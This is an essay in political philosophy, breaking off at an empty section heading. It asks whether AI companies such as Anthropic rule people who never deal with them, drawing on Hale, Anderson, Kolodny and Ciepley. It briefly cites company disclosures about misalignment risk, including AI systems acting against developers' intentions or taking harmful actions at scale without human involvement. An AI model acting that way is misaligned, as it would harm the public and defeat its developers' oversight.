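# Technology companies as private governments, and whether they rule people outside them

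## What it means to govern, and who stands outside a company

According to several theories in political philosophy, law and history, companies can govern people in roughly the way states do. These theories mostly concern employees, the inhabitants of lands that trading companies once held, or the sellers and buyers who depend on an online marketplace. All of them take a company's orders or accept its terms. Companies' decisions also affect people who have no dealings with them, and it is much less clear what the theories imply about those people.

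A schoolteacher in northern Malawi may never have used an AI product, owned shares in a technology company, worked for one or signed a contract with one. In San Francisco, the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimate how likely their systems are to cause a catastrophe, and its leaders decide what to build, use and release. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company judged the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions) to be low. It thought severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice was "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Some of the harm it considered could begin with its own internal use of the models, so the schoolteacher is exposed to the risk even if she never uses them.

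On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The decision may well have made the schoolteacher safer, but she had no more part in it than in the earlier decisions.

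Her case raises three questions that people often treat as one: whether the company has power over her, whether that power is a form of rule, and whether it is legitimate. A drunk driver has power over nearby pedestrians but does not rule them, and a colonial governor rules people but may have no right to do so.

### The state, and government in the wide sense

The usual definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. He defined the state by its means because he thought no definition by its ends would work. "Legitimate" here means that people consider the force legitimate, whether or not they are right. People other than officials, such as licensed security guards, may also use force, but only as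 far as the state permits. By this test no AI company is a state, since none claims to decide who may use force in a territory.

Robert Lee Hale, an American lawyer and economist who taught at Columbia University in the first half of the twentieth century, thought that states are not the only bodies that govern. In unpublished papers quoted in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases* (Samuels, 1973), he wrote that government exists wherever some people "can tell others what they must do" and disobedience carries a penalty. This definition does not mention force or territory, and the person giving the instruction need not hold public office.

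The penalty can be the loss of something a person needs. Hale reached this view through property law. The law forbids everyone except the owner to use a thing, but the owner can lift the ban for a particular person and set conditions for doing so. If the thing is a factory where people hope to work, or the only housing in town, they will do a lot to meet those conditions. The state backs the owner's power because its courts enforce the ban.

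Read literally, this makes nearly everyone a governor, since a shopper who threatens to buy elsewhere also sets terms and imposes a loss if the seller refuses. Hale accepted that everyone who bargains coerces a little. Samuels found that Hale used "government" sometimes for all this mutual pressure and sometimes only for people whose power greatly exceeds the other side's power to resist. The narrower use is more helpful, though Hale didn't specify how much greater that power must be. He did insist that the distinction between strong and weak governing power is separate from the distinction between official and private power.

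Government in the wide sense is any arrangement in which some people can give orders to others in some part of life and punish them for disobeying. To rule means the same as to govern. The state is one kind of government, and a workplace can be another. *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (Anderson, 2015) describes the workplace this way.

Hale also argued that such government can extend beyond an organisation's own members. His example was the closed shop, an agreement under which employers hire only members of a trade union. He wrote that a union that wins one across a whole trade governs outsiders too. Those outsiders are told to join or find other work, and they face a penalty for refusing, whereas nobody at Anthropic has told the schoolteacher to do anything.

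### Power, authority, sovereignty and legitimacy

In the broadest sense, power is the ability to affect people. The political theorist Steven Lukes proposed that exercising power over people means affecting them in a way that goes against their interests, a definition that *Lukes on power* (2010) reports and finds too generic. On an older approach, which goes back to Robert Dahl's work in the 1950s, A has power over B to the extent that A can change B's behaviour. If a chemical plant fouls a river, Lukes's definition implies that its owners exercise power over the people downstream as soon as the water harms them, even if those people have never heard of the plant. On Dahl's approach, the owners must also get them to act differently. Much of the disagreement about companies and outsiders begins with the choice between these two definitions.

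Authority is a recognised right to direct people, which the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff called the right to command and, with it, the right to be obeyed. A mugger has power but no authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two meanings of the word. A body has authority in fact when people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to command, and it has authority in the moral sense when it really does have that right. Either kind can be limited in scope. A manager may decide what an employee does at work, for example, but not whether the employee should do something dangerous or immoral. Authority is also limited to particular people. A state's subjects may owe it obedience, while foreigners have at most a duty not to interfere with it.

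Government in Hale's sense does not require authority. A gang that collects protection money governs in this sense because it gives orders and punishes refusal, even though its victims do not think it has any right to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Supremacy separates a sovereign from a police chief or a corporate executive, whose decisions a higher body can reverse. Sovereignty can cover some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for example, are sovereign over defence but share control of trade and currency with the Union. So it makes sense to ask whether someone has final authority in a single field. The usual definition still ties that authority to a territory, but the legal scholar Frank Pasquale drops this requirement in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*.

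Legitimacy is the entitlement to rule. Weber used the word descriptively, so that a regime is legitimate if the people living under it believe it is. Most philosophers use it as a standard that a regime can fail whatever people believe, so a government that stayed popular by controlling the news might be legitimate only in Weber's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a further split among these philosophers. For John Rawls, legitimacy justifies coercive political power, and for Joseph Raz, it distinguishes real authority from authority that people merely accept. Both accounts concern people who coerce or command, so although the owners of the chemical plant do wrong when they pollute the river, "illegitimate" would be a strange word for that wrong.

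### The circles around a company

What people can do about a company's decisions depends on how closely they are connected to it. The table shows the usual position in countries such as the United States, though details differ between legal systems.

| Circle | Receives instructions? | Can leave? | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | No | Yes, by selling | Votes on some matters; can sue over misleading disclosures and some breaches of duty |
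| Directors | Few; they set the company's course within the law and its charter | Yes, by resigning | A vote on the board, and legal duties to the company |
| Workers | Yes, daily | Yes, at the cost of their pay | Employment law, which in the United States gives few grounds for complaint |
| Contract partners | Only what the contract lays down | Yes, when the contract ends or by paying to break it | Can sue on the contract |
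| Users and customers | Terms of use | Yes, though dependence can make it costly | Contract and consumer law |
| Non-members at home | None | They have no relationship to end | Can sue over some harms; can vote for the lawmakers who regulate the company |
| Non-members abroad | None | They have no relationship to end | Uncertain claims in foreign courts; usually no vote where the company has its home |

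These groups overlap. A worker may own shares, and someone saving for a pension may hold them through a fund without knowing it. A non-member is a person who belongs to none of the groups in the first five rows.

Leaving means something different in the last two rows. A worker can escape the company's instructions by resigning, and a user can do so by closing an account. The schoolteacher receives no instructions from the company, and if the danger is worldwide, she cannot escape it even by emigrating. The same is true of a non-member in California, but a Californian who is a citizen helps elect the legislators who can regulate the company. The schoolteacher belongs to a foreign public, meaning the people of a country other than the one whose law created the company and mainly regulates it.

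Information follows the same pattern. A company that offers shares on Wall Street has to tell investors what could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages Anthropic filed in October 2026. The schoolteacher can read them too, if she hears of them, but the duty to disclose exists to protect investors.

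Anthropic has said it accepts a wider duty. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company described its charter as developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, wrote that it owes the public an honest accounting of its work. The company also asked 81,000 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, but all of them were Claude users.

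### Frontier AI companies and catastrophic risk

A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software or help with research in biology, so its makers cannot foresee everything that people will do with it. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social breakdown. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's filing covered two routes to such harm: people could use AI models to build deadly weapons, and AI systems could take harmful actions at scale with no human involved. The company planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), while also stressing that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive.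 The schoolteacher may live out her life without any of this happening, but the company decides how large a chance of it to accept.

### Why it matters whether this is rule

If a company only endangers people, the usual remedies are safety rules, compensation and perhaps a treaty between governments. Under most democratic theories, people who are ruled also have a claim to a say in how they are ruled.

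Theorists disagree about what gives people this claim. On the all-subjected principle, a say belongs to the people whom an authority commands and can coerce. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces this reasoning to Locke and Rousseau, who thought that a government's coercive command over its subjects needed a justification, which citizens' political rights helped to provide. On the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) describes the underlying thought as wanting a say in decisions that "significantly affect my life".

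Fung and Gray take an example from a novel by Neal Stephenson. A billionaire in Texas tries to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, and some countries get milder weather while others get worse storms. On the all-affected principle, people everywhere should have a say over the project. But the billionaire gives foreigners no orders, so on the all-subjected principle they have no claim against him.

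The all-affected and all-subjected principles once gave much the same answer about who should have a vote. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, imagines something like Japan just before Commodore Perry's fleet arrived in the 1850s, where the government's decisions affected only people in Japan and its laws bound only them. Either principle would then give the vote to everyone in Japan and nobody else. The answers differ once people can act at a distance, and even the all-subjected principle then includes some foreigners, because states claim the right to prosecute people anywhere in the world for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue that the best version of the all-subjected principle still has serious difficulties, and that it might work better as part of the all-affected principle, with being ruled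 counted as one way of being affected.

Even under the all-affected principle, the schoolteacher's claim on Anthropic can depend on whether Anthropic counts as a government. Dahl framed the principle for the decisions of governments, and Goodin keeps that limit. Many other theorists extend it to companies, charities and individuals, and on their version she has a claim whether or not Anthropic is a government.

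The wider wording creates problems, some of which Dahl saw. Each decision might need its own electorate, and a friend of his in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in United States elections. Fung and Gray answer part of this by pointing out that influence can take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders. Anna Stilz, a political theorist, objects that a vote protects people poorly when others can easily outvote them, and that giving outsiders influence can stop a group from governing itself by its own priorities.

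Laura Valentini, another political theorist, thinks that decision-makers should almost always consider the interests of the people they affect, but that being affected does not by itself entitle someone to a share in the decision. She was living in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen. She concludes that she should have had some influence, because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country. By that test, the schoolteacher would probably have no say in what Anthropic does, since she takes no part in its work, although the company would still have to weigh her interests.

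## Private government: the employer as ruler

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has made perhaps the best-known recent case that companies govern people. In two lectures at Princeton in March 2015, published as a book two years later, Anderson argued that most American workers live under rule they would call dictatorship if a state practised it.

In her second lecture, Anderson describes an imaginary society that she then reveals to be an ordinary American firm. Nearly everyone in it has a superior whom they must obey. Orders can change without notice, nobody elects the people at the top, and superiors may read their inferiors' email or search their bodies. The government owns all the equipment and plans production from the centre. It cannot imprison or execute anyone, so its most common penalty is exile. The society's dictator is the firm's chief executive,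 and exile means dismissal.

Anderson thinks people miss the resemblance between employers and governments for historical reasons. The Levellers, radicals of the English Civil War, and later Adam Smith hoped that free markets would let most people work for themselves, without answering to lords, guilds or masters. But cotton mills and railways needed many workers and more capital than a worker could raise, and most people ended up working for somebody else. In Anderson's view, many economists and politicians still talk about employees as if they were Smith's independent butcher and baker, though the conditions that made the old case for markets plausible are gone.

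### Orders that are none of your business

Like Hale, Anderson counts any power to give orders backed by penalties as government, even if an order is a single instruction to one person rather than a general law. She points out that this usage is old. In 1776 John Adams wrote to his wife about the government of children, apprentices and students as well as of colonies.

For Anderson, a matter is private from you if it is none of your business. This implies at least one of the following: you have no right to know about it, your interests carry no weight in decisions about it, or you have no right to take part in those decisions or to call anyone to account for them. The same thing can therefore be private from some people and public to others. Outsiders have no claim to see a private club's accounts, but its members can go to meetings, insist that the club consider their interests, and hold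 its officers responsible. "Private" in this sense does not mean belonging to the private sector, so a state can be private too. Under an absolute monarch, affairs of state are the ruler's business alone, and it took centuries of struggle to make them the people's business.

Her test for private government has two conditions, and a person is subject to it only if both hold:

- (a) authorities can order the person around in some domain of life and impose sanctions for disobedience;
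- (b) across a wide range of cases, they treat it as none of the person's business what they order or why they punish.

A cooperative whose workers elect and can dismiss their manager meets the first condition but not the second. Most firms fall somewhere along a scale, because laws, customs and other pressures limit what managers can do.

### How far an employer's authority reaches

Anderson's main evidence is legal. Employment in the United States is "at will" by default, which lets an employer dismiss a worker for any reason or none, with exceptions, notably for discrimination, family and medical leave, and union activity. Outside those exceptions, an employer can punish almost anything a worker does, on duty or off, by ending the job. Few workers negotiate these terms. Even if an employee handbook promises limits, a standard disclaimer cancels the promise in most states.

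Employers' power extends to what workers say in their own time. When Anderson lectured, only about half of American workers had even partial legal protection for off-duty speech. She cites Ohio miners who said in 2012 that they had been made to attend a rally for Mitt Romney. She also cites a boss who fired a worker for being too attractive, in a case that reached Iowa's Supreme Court.

Two of her examples concern the home. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company's Sociological Department sent inspectors to workers' houses unannounced. To qualify for Ford's wage of $5 a day, a worker had to keep a clean home, eat a diet the company thought healthy, avoid alcohol, take in no boarders and not spend too much on relatives abroad. A century later, Pennsylvania State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they did not complete a health survey that asked about their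 sexual conduct, plans for pregnancy and personal finances. It suspended the fee in 2013 after an uproar. The retreat suggests public anger can restrain an employer, but the staff gained no right to be consulted next time.

These cases are much better evidence of what employers are allowed to do than of what they usually do. Anderson accepts this, and says that competition, social norms, lack of interest and simple decency keep most bosses from using their full authority. She objects that workers depend on that restraint, and explains why this matters by distinguishing three kinds of freedom.

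### Three kinds of freedom and four remedies

People have negative freedom when nobody interferes with what they do. They have positive freedom when they have a wide range of options that they can take up. They have republican freedom when they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. Someone alone on a desert island has complete negative and republican freedom but very little positive freedom, because the island offers so few options. A king's favourite may have money, many options and nobody interfering with him, but he lacks republican freedom because the king can imprison him on a whim. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, makes the same point about a slave whose master allows a great deal of latitude.

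According to Anderson, most workers are in a milder version of the favourite's position, because their employers leave them alone in most of their private lives but could stop at any time. So she does not regard all regulation as a loss of liberty. A law against firing people for being gay takes some negative freedom from employers, but it gives workers more freedom of all three kinds. They can live openly without interference, have more ways to live and no longer depend on a manager's tolerance.

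She considers four ways of protecting people under any government, and applies each to the workplace.

Exit means being able to leave. Anderson wants a strong legal presumption against noncompete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival after they quit. She notes that California prohibits them and has a thriving economy.

The rule of law would require employers to announce rules in advance, apply them equally and hear workers out before punishing them. But it can only partly constrain employers, because running a firm requires giving workers specific orders. Traffic law lets drivers choose their own destinations, while Walmart has to tell its drivers where to go and when to arrive. Managers must also be able to reassign people when someone is ill or a machine breaks.

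Rights would set minimum conditions that every employer had to meet. To show why they are needed, Anderson cites Nabisco, which once threatened to suspend women on its production line for using the toilet and told them to urinate in their clothes. The federal safety agency did not issue a rule requiring employers to let workers use the toilet until 1998. But these rights have to be uniform across very different workplaces, and the state enforces them poorly for the workers who most need them.

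Voice means a share in running the firm. Anderson thinks nothing can replace it, because exit, rules and rights limit a dictatorship without making it answerable to the people under it. She does not insist on one form of voice. Worker-owned firms may find it hard to settle disagreements among members with different skills, and unions by then represented only 11.1 per cent of American workers. She speaks most warmly of German codetermination, under which workers help govern the firm.

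### Whether workers can simply quit

Many of Anderson's critics reply that a person who can leave is not being ruled. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made the best-known version of this argument in 1972. An employer who tells a worker to type a letter, they wrote, is like a shopper who tells a grocer to sell tuna and not bread. The most either side can do is stop dealing with the other. On this view, a firm is a web of contracts between people trading with one another, and authority is an illusion. LSE's *Book Review* (2017) summarises the idea as treating an order like a price, which the customer is free to refuse.

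Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Managers can also impose penalties short of dismissal, such as worse hours, lower pay or dirtier work. A worker who quits leaves the boss in place and usually loses any claim to unemployment insurance. Anderson compares workers' consent to take a job with women's consent to marry under the old English law, by which a wife lost her property and legal independence to her husband. She argues that even if the law had allowed divorce on demand, women's consent would not have justified a system in which every marriage began on those terms.

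Her reply may be too quick in one respect. Kim (2024), in *Subjection to Authority in the Workplace*, argues that Alchian and Demsetz did recognise orders and discipline inside the firm, since their theory gives a manager the job of monitoring the team. But they can still deny that taking orders makes anyone a subordinate. Kim's example is a rich engineer who plays the violin in an amateur orchestra. The conductor tells him how loudly to play and may move him to the second violins against his wishes. He obeys even when he disagrees about the music, because an orchestra cannot work otherwise. But he could quit at any time and lose nothing important, so it would be odd to say that the conductor rules him, even though the conductor can give him orders and impose sanctions.

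Kim concludes that workers are subject to authority because they both take orders at work and live in a society that leaves most people no reasonable alternative to having a boss. This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in condition (a), which would count the conductor as governing the violinist. Hale's condition that the penalty be serious enough to overcome resistance would help to exclude the conductor. But adding it makes Anderson's case depend on facts about the labour market, and the economist Tyler Cowen disputes her account of them.

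Cetty summarises Cowen's commentary from the 2017 book in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*. Cowen doubts that many firms are monopsonists, buyers of labour with little or no competition. He says that Walmart is one only in a few parts of the country. He argues that even a monopsonist would have reason to offer pleasant conditions, because it could then attract staff without raising everyone's pay. He also thinks that employers often use their discretion to benefit other workers, for instance when they dismiss someone who posts racist comments online. Cowen grants that leaving a job is expensive for most people, but he blames the government for linking health insurance, pensions and immigration status to employment.

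Cetty, writing for the Economic Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, replies that Cowen's idea of monopsony is out of date. Even in a town with many employers, each can have power over its staff, because finding an equivalent job takes time and money. If workers could trade freedom for pay as Cowen supposes, dangerous jobs should pay noticeably more. One study Cetty cites finds that workers with the least bargaining power face the greatest risk of injury and get the least extra pay for it.

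Noncompete clauses make quitting riskier. In a survey of 11,505 people, 18.1 per cent were working under one, which implies about 28 million Americans. More than 30 per cent of those with such a clause had learned of it only after accepting the job. Low-paid workers were also affected. In another study, 21 per cent of workers earning below the median were or had been under a noncompete. Unemployment also makes quitting riskier. It averaged 6.2 per cent between 1979 and 2019, and 11.9 per cent for Black workers. Few people avoided having an employer by working for themselves, since self-employment was the main job of only 6.9 per cent of workers in 2017.

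Cetty's paper is part of a project to re-establish the view that workers and employers do not bargain as equals, and Anderson wrote its preface, so it is not a neutral source. Most of its figures also stop at 2020. Even so, they make it hard to believe that workers in general can leave their jobs as easily as shoppers change grocers. They don't show that every worker is trapped, and an engineer with scarce skills may have little to fear from a boss. The Gallup survey that Cetty uses against Cowen found that 40 per cent of American workers had good jobs by their own standards and 16 per cent had bad ones.

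The political theorist Jacob Levy says that a free society contains many small "islands of unfreedom", such as churches with strict doctrines, which people may choose to join. Cetty replies that hardly anyone needs to join a church or a book club in order to eat. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan would address this by giving everyone a basic income, so that staying in a job became a real choice. If Kim is right, this would remove much of what makes a boss a ruler. But Kim does not think that making it easier to quit is the right answer, because a just society still needs some people to work under direction.

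### How a boss differs from a state

A review published by the Independent Institute questions Anderson's comparison of employers with the state, which is heavily armed and much harder to leave than a job. In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy (2021) defends this comparison more fully than she does. He asks whether a boss's authority is similar enough to a state's to call for similar limits. By authority he means the control that bosses and states have in practice, whether or not it is morally justified.

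The most obvious difference between employers and states is that states can use force. A worker who disobeys a boss may lose their job but will not go to prison. González-Ricoy answers that the fear of unemployment can control people as effectively as some threats of force. He also denies that force is the reason a state needs democratic control. A state may coerce nobody when it apologises for a past wrong, changes the physical environment or decides how to use its own property, but citizens still expect to control what it does.

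The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that voluntariness is the most significant difference, since people choose their employers but seldom their country. González-Ricoy replies that moving to the next town is usually far easier than emigrating, yet nobody concludes that mayors need no checks. As long as people stay in a town, its decisions affect their basic interests day after day, and the same is true of an employer's decisions while they stay in a job. This is consistent with Kim's orchestra example, because an amateur violinist has no basic interest at stake in the performance.

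States also regulate more of life than bosses do. A boss can forbid a crucifix at work but cannot ban a religion. Within working hours, however, a boss's orders are far more detailed than a state's laws. Kolodny, in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, adds that most laws in a liberal state set a framework within which people pursue their own aims, whereas a boss tells people what to aim at. This difference makes the boss look more like a ruler.

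Finally, a firm's authority is subordinate to the state's. Courts can overrule it, and workers in a democracy already help elect the people who write employment law. González-Ricoy doesn't think this settles the matter. If voters gave one person unlimited power for life, that person's office would be undemocratic even though the vote was democratic. And electing a national parliament doesn't make it pointless to elect town councils.

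He establishes a fairly modest claim, that firms have a "pro tanto" requirement (one that other considerations can outweigh) to respect civil liberties, follow fair procedures and answer to the people they direct. The main competing consideration is efficiency. Firms exist partly because giving orders is cheaper than renegotiating a contract whenever circumstances change, and Cowen cites a study in which codetermination reduced shareholder value by about 26 per cent. Anderson asks why this should count against the German system if workers receive a larger share of what they produce. A later study of German companies by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that giving workers seats on the board increased capital investment. This is good evidence against the prediction that worker representation drives capital away, though it is less informative about stronger forms of workplace democracy.

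Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubts that government is the right focus. In *Private Government*, a review of Anderson's book, Blanc (2018) reports that Kolodny's 2017 commentary on Anderson points to people who toil at home or under the eyes of clients and have no boss. Kolodny asks what, apart from abuse, is wrong with being subject to another person's will and, if something is wrong with it, why Anderson does not demand for workers everything that citizens have. Anderson replied that being an inferior at work damages a person's autonomy, standing and esteem, and that she limits her demand for democracy only because production needs coordination. Blanc observes that this leaves open how much weight coordination should get.

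In his longer paper, Kolodny argues that many complaints about work are "bossless", because a self-employed person could have them too. For example, a self-employed worker may have to accept dangerous conditions because competitors do. But suppose a boss has good business reasons for either keeping or dismissing an employee, and tells him, "wash my car or you're fired". The employee has a complaint even though outright dismissal would not have wronged him. Kolodny thinks the complaint is that the boss has used his office for his own ends and so set himself above the employee as a person. On this account, authority at work can be acceptable if it serves a purpose that benefits people generally and the boss uses no more discretion than that purpose requires. Anderson would still want workers to have a voice, because a conscientious boss who answers to nobody resembles the benevolent king.

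### People the company has never employed

Ford's inspections show that Anderson's test, as worded, can cover people a company doesn't employ. A worker's wife was not necessarily on the payroll, but the family could lose the five-dollar wage if the house was dirty. In practice she had to meet Ford's standards too, so it is reasonable to say that Ford governed the household through the husband's job. Workers' relatives abroad were in a different position. Ford discouraged workers from sending them much money, so some presumably received less, but Ford gave the relatives no instructions and had no penalty to impose on them if they displeased it.

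Anthropic gives the schoolteacher in Malawi no orders and has nothing to withhold from her, so condition (a) fails. Condition (b) seems to describe her position well, in some ways better than an employee's, because she has no manager to complain to and no standing to demand that the company weigh her interests, whatever it promises humanity in its charter.

Strictly, though, condition (b) does not apply to her. It concerns the orders and punishments that a government treats as none of its subjects' business, and she receives neither. The wider idea of privacy behind the condition does fit her, but Anderson finds nothing wrong with that idea in itself. The club's affairs are private from everyone else in town, but that does not mean the club rules the town. Anderson argues that exclusion becomes objectionable when the people who have no say must follow orders.

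So the theory could not cover non-members just by dropping condition (a), because every club and household would then be a private government over all the strangers it does not consult. The theory would need a replacement condition, perhaps that the authorities can expose a person to serious harm that the person cannot avoid. The schoolteacher would then count as a subject, but so would people who live downstream of a chemical plant and, briefly, a pedestrian in front of a drunk driver. Requiring the power to be lasting would exclude the driver but not the plant.

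González-Ricoy argues that a state needs democratic control even when it coerces nobody. This does not show that a company that commands none of a country's people owes them the same control. His examples are acts of a state that already governs the people concerned, so they show that citizens' claims on their own state extend beyond its commands.

A condition wide enough to cover both the worker and the schoolteacher would leave out what Anderson found objectionable about having a boss. A worker spends the day pursuing aims that someone else has set, and may watch what she says in the evening in case her boss objects. The schoolteacher teaches and lives much as she would if Anthropic did not exist. A catastrophe would hurt her far more than dismissal hurts most workers, but the threat of it does not direct her life. The remedies would also fit her case less well, since she has no job at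 Anthropic to leave and no punishment to appeal against.

Kolodny's account would need a different adjustment. He counts the ability to shape someone's surroundings as power over them, so his account can apply even though Anthropic gives the schoolteacher no orders. But he holds that inferiority exists only in lasting relations between individual people, and that it makes no sense to call someone inferior to a company. The schoolteacher's complaint would have to be about the people who run Anthropic, and would depend on whether the schoolteacher has any lasting relation to them without having met them.

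Anderson's first lecture contains an idea that fits the schoolteacher's case better than private government does. She distinguishes hierarchies of authority, in which some people give others orders, from hierarchies of esteem and of standing. In a hierarchy of standing, the interests of those at the top count, and others may neglect the interests of those at the bottom. Anderson says the three usually go together, as they do in a factory where the foreman gives the orders, expects deference and need not care how tired anyone is. But the company may be free to neglect the schoolteacher's interests even though nobody there can give her orders. Anderson's definition of republican freedom does not mention orders either, so the schoolteacher could lack that freedom even though, by Anderson's test, the company does not govern her.

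## The corporation as a body created by public charter

While Anderson starts from what bosses can do to workers, the political theorist David Ciepley starts from the source of bosses' authority, which he traces to the state. His theory might cover more people than Anderson's, because a company that gets its powers from the public may owe something to the whole public, including people who never take its orders.

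In *Beyond Public and Private*, Ciepley (2013) calls corporations "franchise governments". In old English law, a franchise was a privilege that the Crown granted to a subject, such as the right to hold a market or run a ferry. Ciepley thinks a corporation holds such a privilege. The state makes it a legal person in its dealings with outsiders and gives its managers authority over the people inside, while private investors organise it and put up the money. He concludes that corporations are neither public nor private, and that the law should treat them as a separate category.

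A government creates a corporation by granting it a charter. Monarchs and parliaments used to issue charters one at a time, as Elizabeth I did for the East India Company. The founders of an American corporation now file a certificate with a state government, and the state's corporation law gives the corporation its powers.

### What a charter supplies

Suppose ten people put in 10 each to build a chemical works. If they just agree to go into business together, the law treats them as partners, and the works and its debts belong to them.

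A charter makes the firm a legal person distinct from its investors. The firm can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when an investor dies. Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, describes legal personhood and perpetual existence as "State-like attributes" that help companies accumulate capital over time.

The charter also locks the 100 inside the firm. In a partnership, if a partner, Ruth, ran up gambling debts, her creditors could go after the firm's assets, and if she left, she could take her portion out. Either might force the others to sell equipment. In a corporation, her creditors can take her shares but not the company's assets, and Ruth can get her money back only by selling her shares. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman call the protection against her creditors entity shielding. Ciepley, in *Privatizing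 Sovereignty, Socializing Property*, writes that their work persuaded him that shareholders do not own a company's assets. Shareholders cannot use the assets, sell them, borrow against them or keep others away from them, and they have no right to the profits until the managers decide to pay some out.

Limited liability protects shareholders' personal property from the firm's creditors. If the firm borrows from a bank and fails, the bank can take the firm's property but not a shareholder's house.

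Finally, the charter puts a board of directors in charge of the property and staff. Ciepley points out that the charter sets up the board, and the board starts running the firm, before the company has issued any shares, so the board's authority does not come from the shareholders, although people usually suppose it does. In *Government by Corporation*, an interview with Paget-Clarke, he gives the example of a university, whose trustees run it and control its property even though it has no shareholders to delegate that power to them.

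Contracts could provide some of these protections. The firm could ask each bank it borrows from to promise not to pursue the investors personally. Entity shielding would be much harder to arrange, because every present and future creditor of the ten investors would have to agree not to seize the works. No contract could limit what investors owe to strangers whom the firm injures, since the strangers have signed nothing.

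The managers' authority is the weakest item on Ciepley's list, because a factory owner with no charter can also hire, fire and give orders, and the worker may notice no difference. The charter does settle who holds that authority, and it lets one board direct far more people than a partnership could hold together.

Some libertarians deny that a corporation needs any special grant. *Corporations*, an entry on Libertarianism.org, sets out a view associated with the historian Robert Hessen. It treats legal personality as a convenience that partnerships can have too, and limited liability as an implicit contract between a company and its lenders. Strangers injured by the company are harder to account for, because they agreed to no such contract. Hessen answers that employers are liable for what their employees do because they direct them. Ordinary shareholders direct nobody, so the law takes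 nothing from the victims by sparing shareholders. This is a good defence of limited liability for a pensioner with fifty shares, but a poor one for a founder who controls the company and is protected too.

History also counts against the contractual view. Zhang and Morley, in *The Modern State and the Rise of the Business Corporation*, argue that business corporations could spread only once states were strong enough to enforce the same rules on many scattered owners. Without that enforcement, so many strangers could not have pooled their money.

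### From a public grant to a public duty

Ciepley's case for expecting more of corporations comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The state grants corporations governing powers.
2. Anyone who receives such powers from the state holds them for public purposes.
3. So corporations owe the public more than other private parties do.

American law still carries traces of the idea that a corporation is created by public charter. Delaware's corporation statute lets the state's attorney general ask a court to revoke a company's charter if the company abuses its "privileges or franchises", though this hardly ever happens to a large business. But in the Dartmouth College case of 1819, the US Supreme Court held that a charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite on its own. Pollman argues in *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty* that the Court's nineteenth-century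 decisions gave crucial support to the features that separate a corporation from the people in it.

The second premise once described ordinary practice. Kaja (2026) notes that British royal charters routinely imposed obligations, whereas most modern corporations have no statement of purpose. Delaware lets people form a corporation for any lawful business. So the premise is now a claim about what the law ought to require. Ciepley asks whether private profit is a good enough reason to create a corporation if its board's authority comes from the public. He suggests that earlier legislators were right to want something more, especially because the people who control a corporation are not liable for the consequences. However, his 2013 article names long-term growth as the main public benefit of corporations, and an ordinary profitable company could claim to provide that already.

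He also asks whether workers, as subjects of the board's government, might have a constitutional right to elect it. The US Constitution guarantees a "Republican Form of Government" only to the states, and the Supreme Court has generally left disputes about the clause to Congress. Even if the argument worked, it would help only people inside the company.

Abraham Singer, another political theorist, accepts that corporations depend on government but denies that this makes them morally special, because markets and contracts depend on government too. A self-employed plumber relies on courts to make her customers pay, on the police to protect her van and on the state's currency. On Hale's view of property, even her ownership of the van is a state-backed power. If everyone with state-backed powers had to use them for public purposes, the plumber would too, and corporations would owe the public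 no more than she does. Ciepley therefore needs something other than public origin to explain why corporations have public duties that she lacks.

The same objection applies to inferring a power's purpose from who granted it. States license marriages, but nobody infers that couples must run their households for the public good. A legislature may create a power so that people can use it for their own ends.

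The best reply is that a charter, unlike the plumber's contract, changes the rights of people who never agreed to it. When the plumber signs a contract, the state enforces terms that both sides accepted, and other people's rights mostly stay as they were. Under a charter, Ruth's creditors lose a claim on the works, and anyone the works injures loses a claim on the investors. Singer could answer that property also binds strangers, since the neighbours never agreed to the plumber owning a van. But the neighbours only have to leave the van alone. Limited liability denies compensation to people a business has injured and leaves the money with investors who stood to profit from it, so it needs a justification that the plumber does not have to give.

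This reply seems sound, but it changes the theory. The corporation's extra duty now comes from the burden that its privilege puts on others, regardless of who granted the privilege. The duty is narrower than Ciepley wanted, because it covers safety and compensation but not most of what a company does. But it is owed to everyone who bears the burden, including people outside the public that issued the charter.

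### When the harm exceeds the assets

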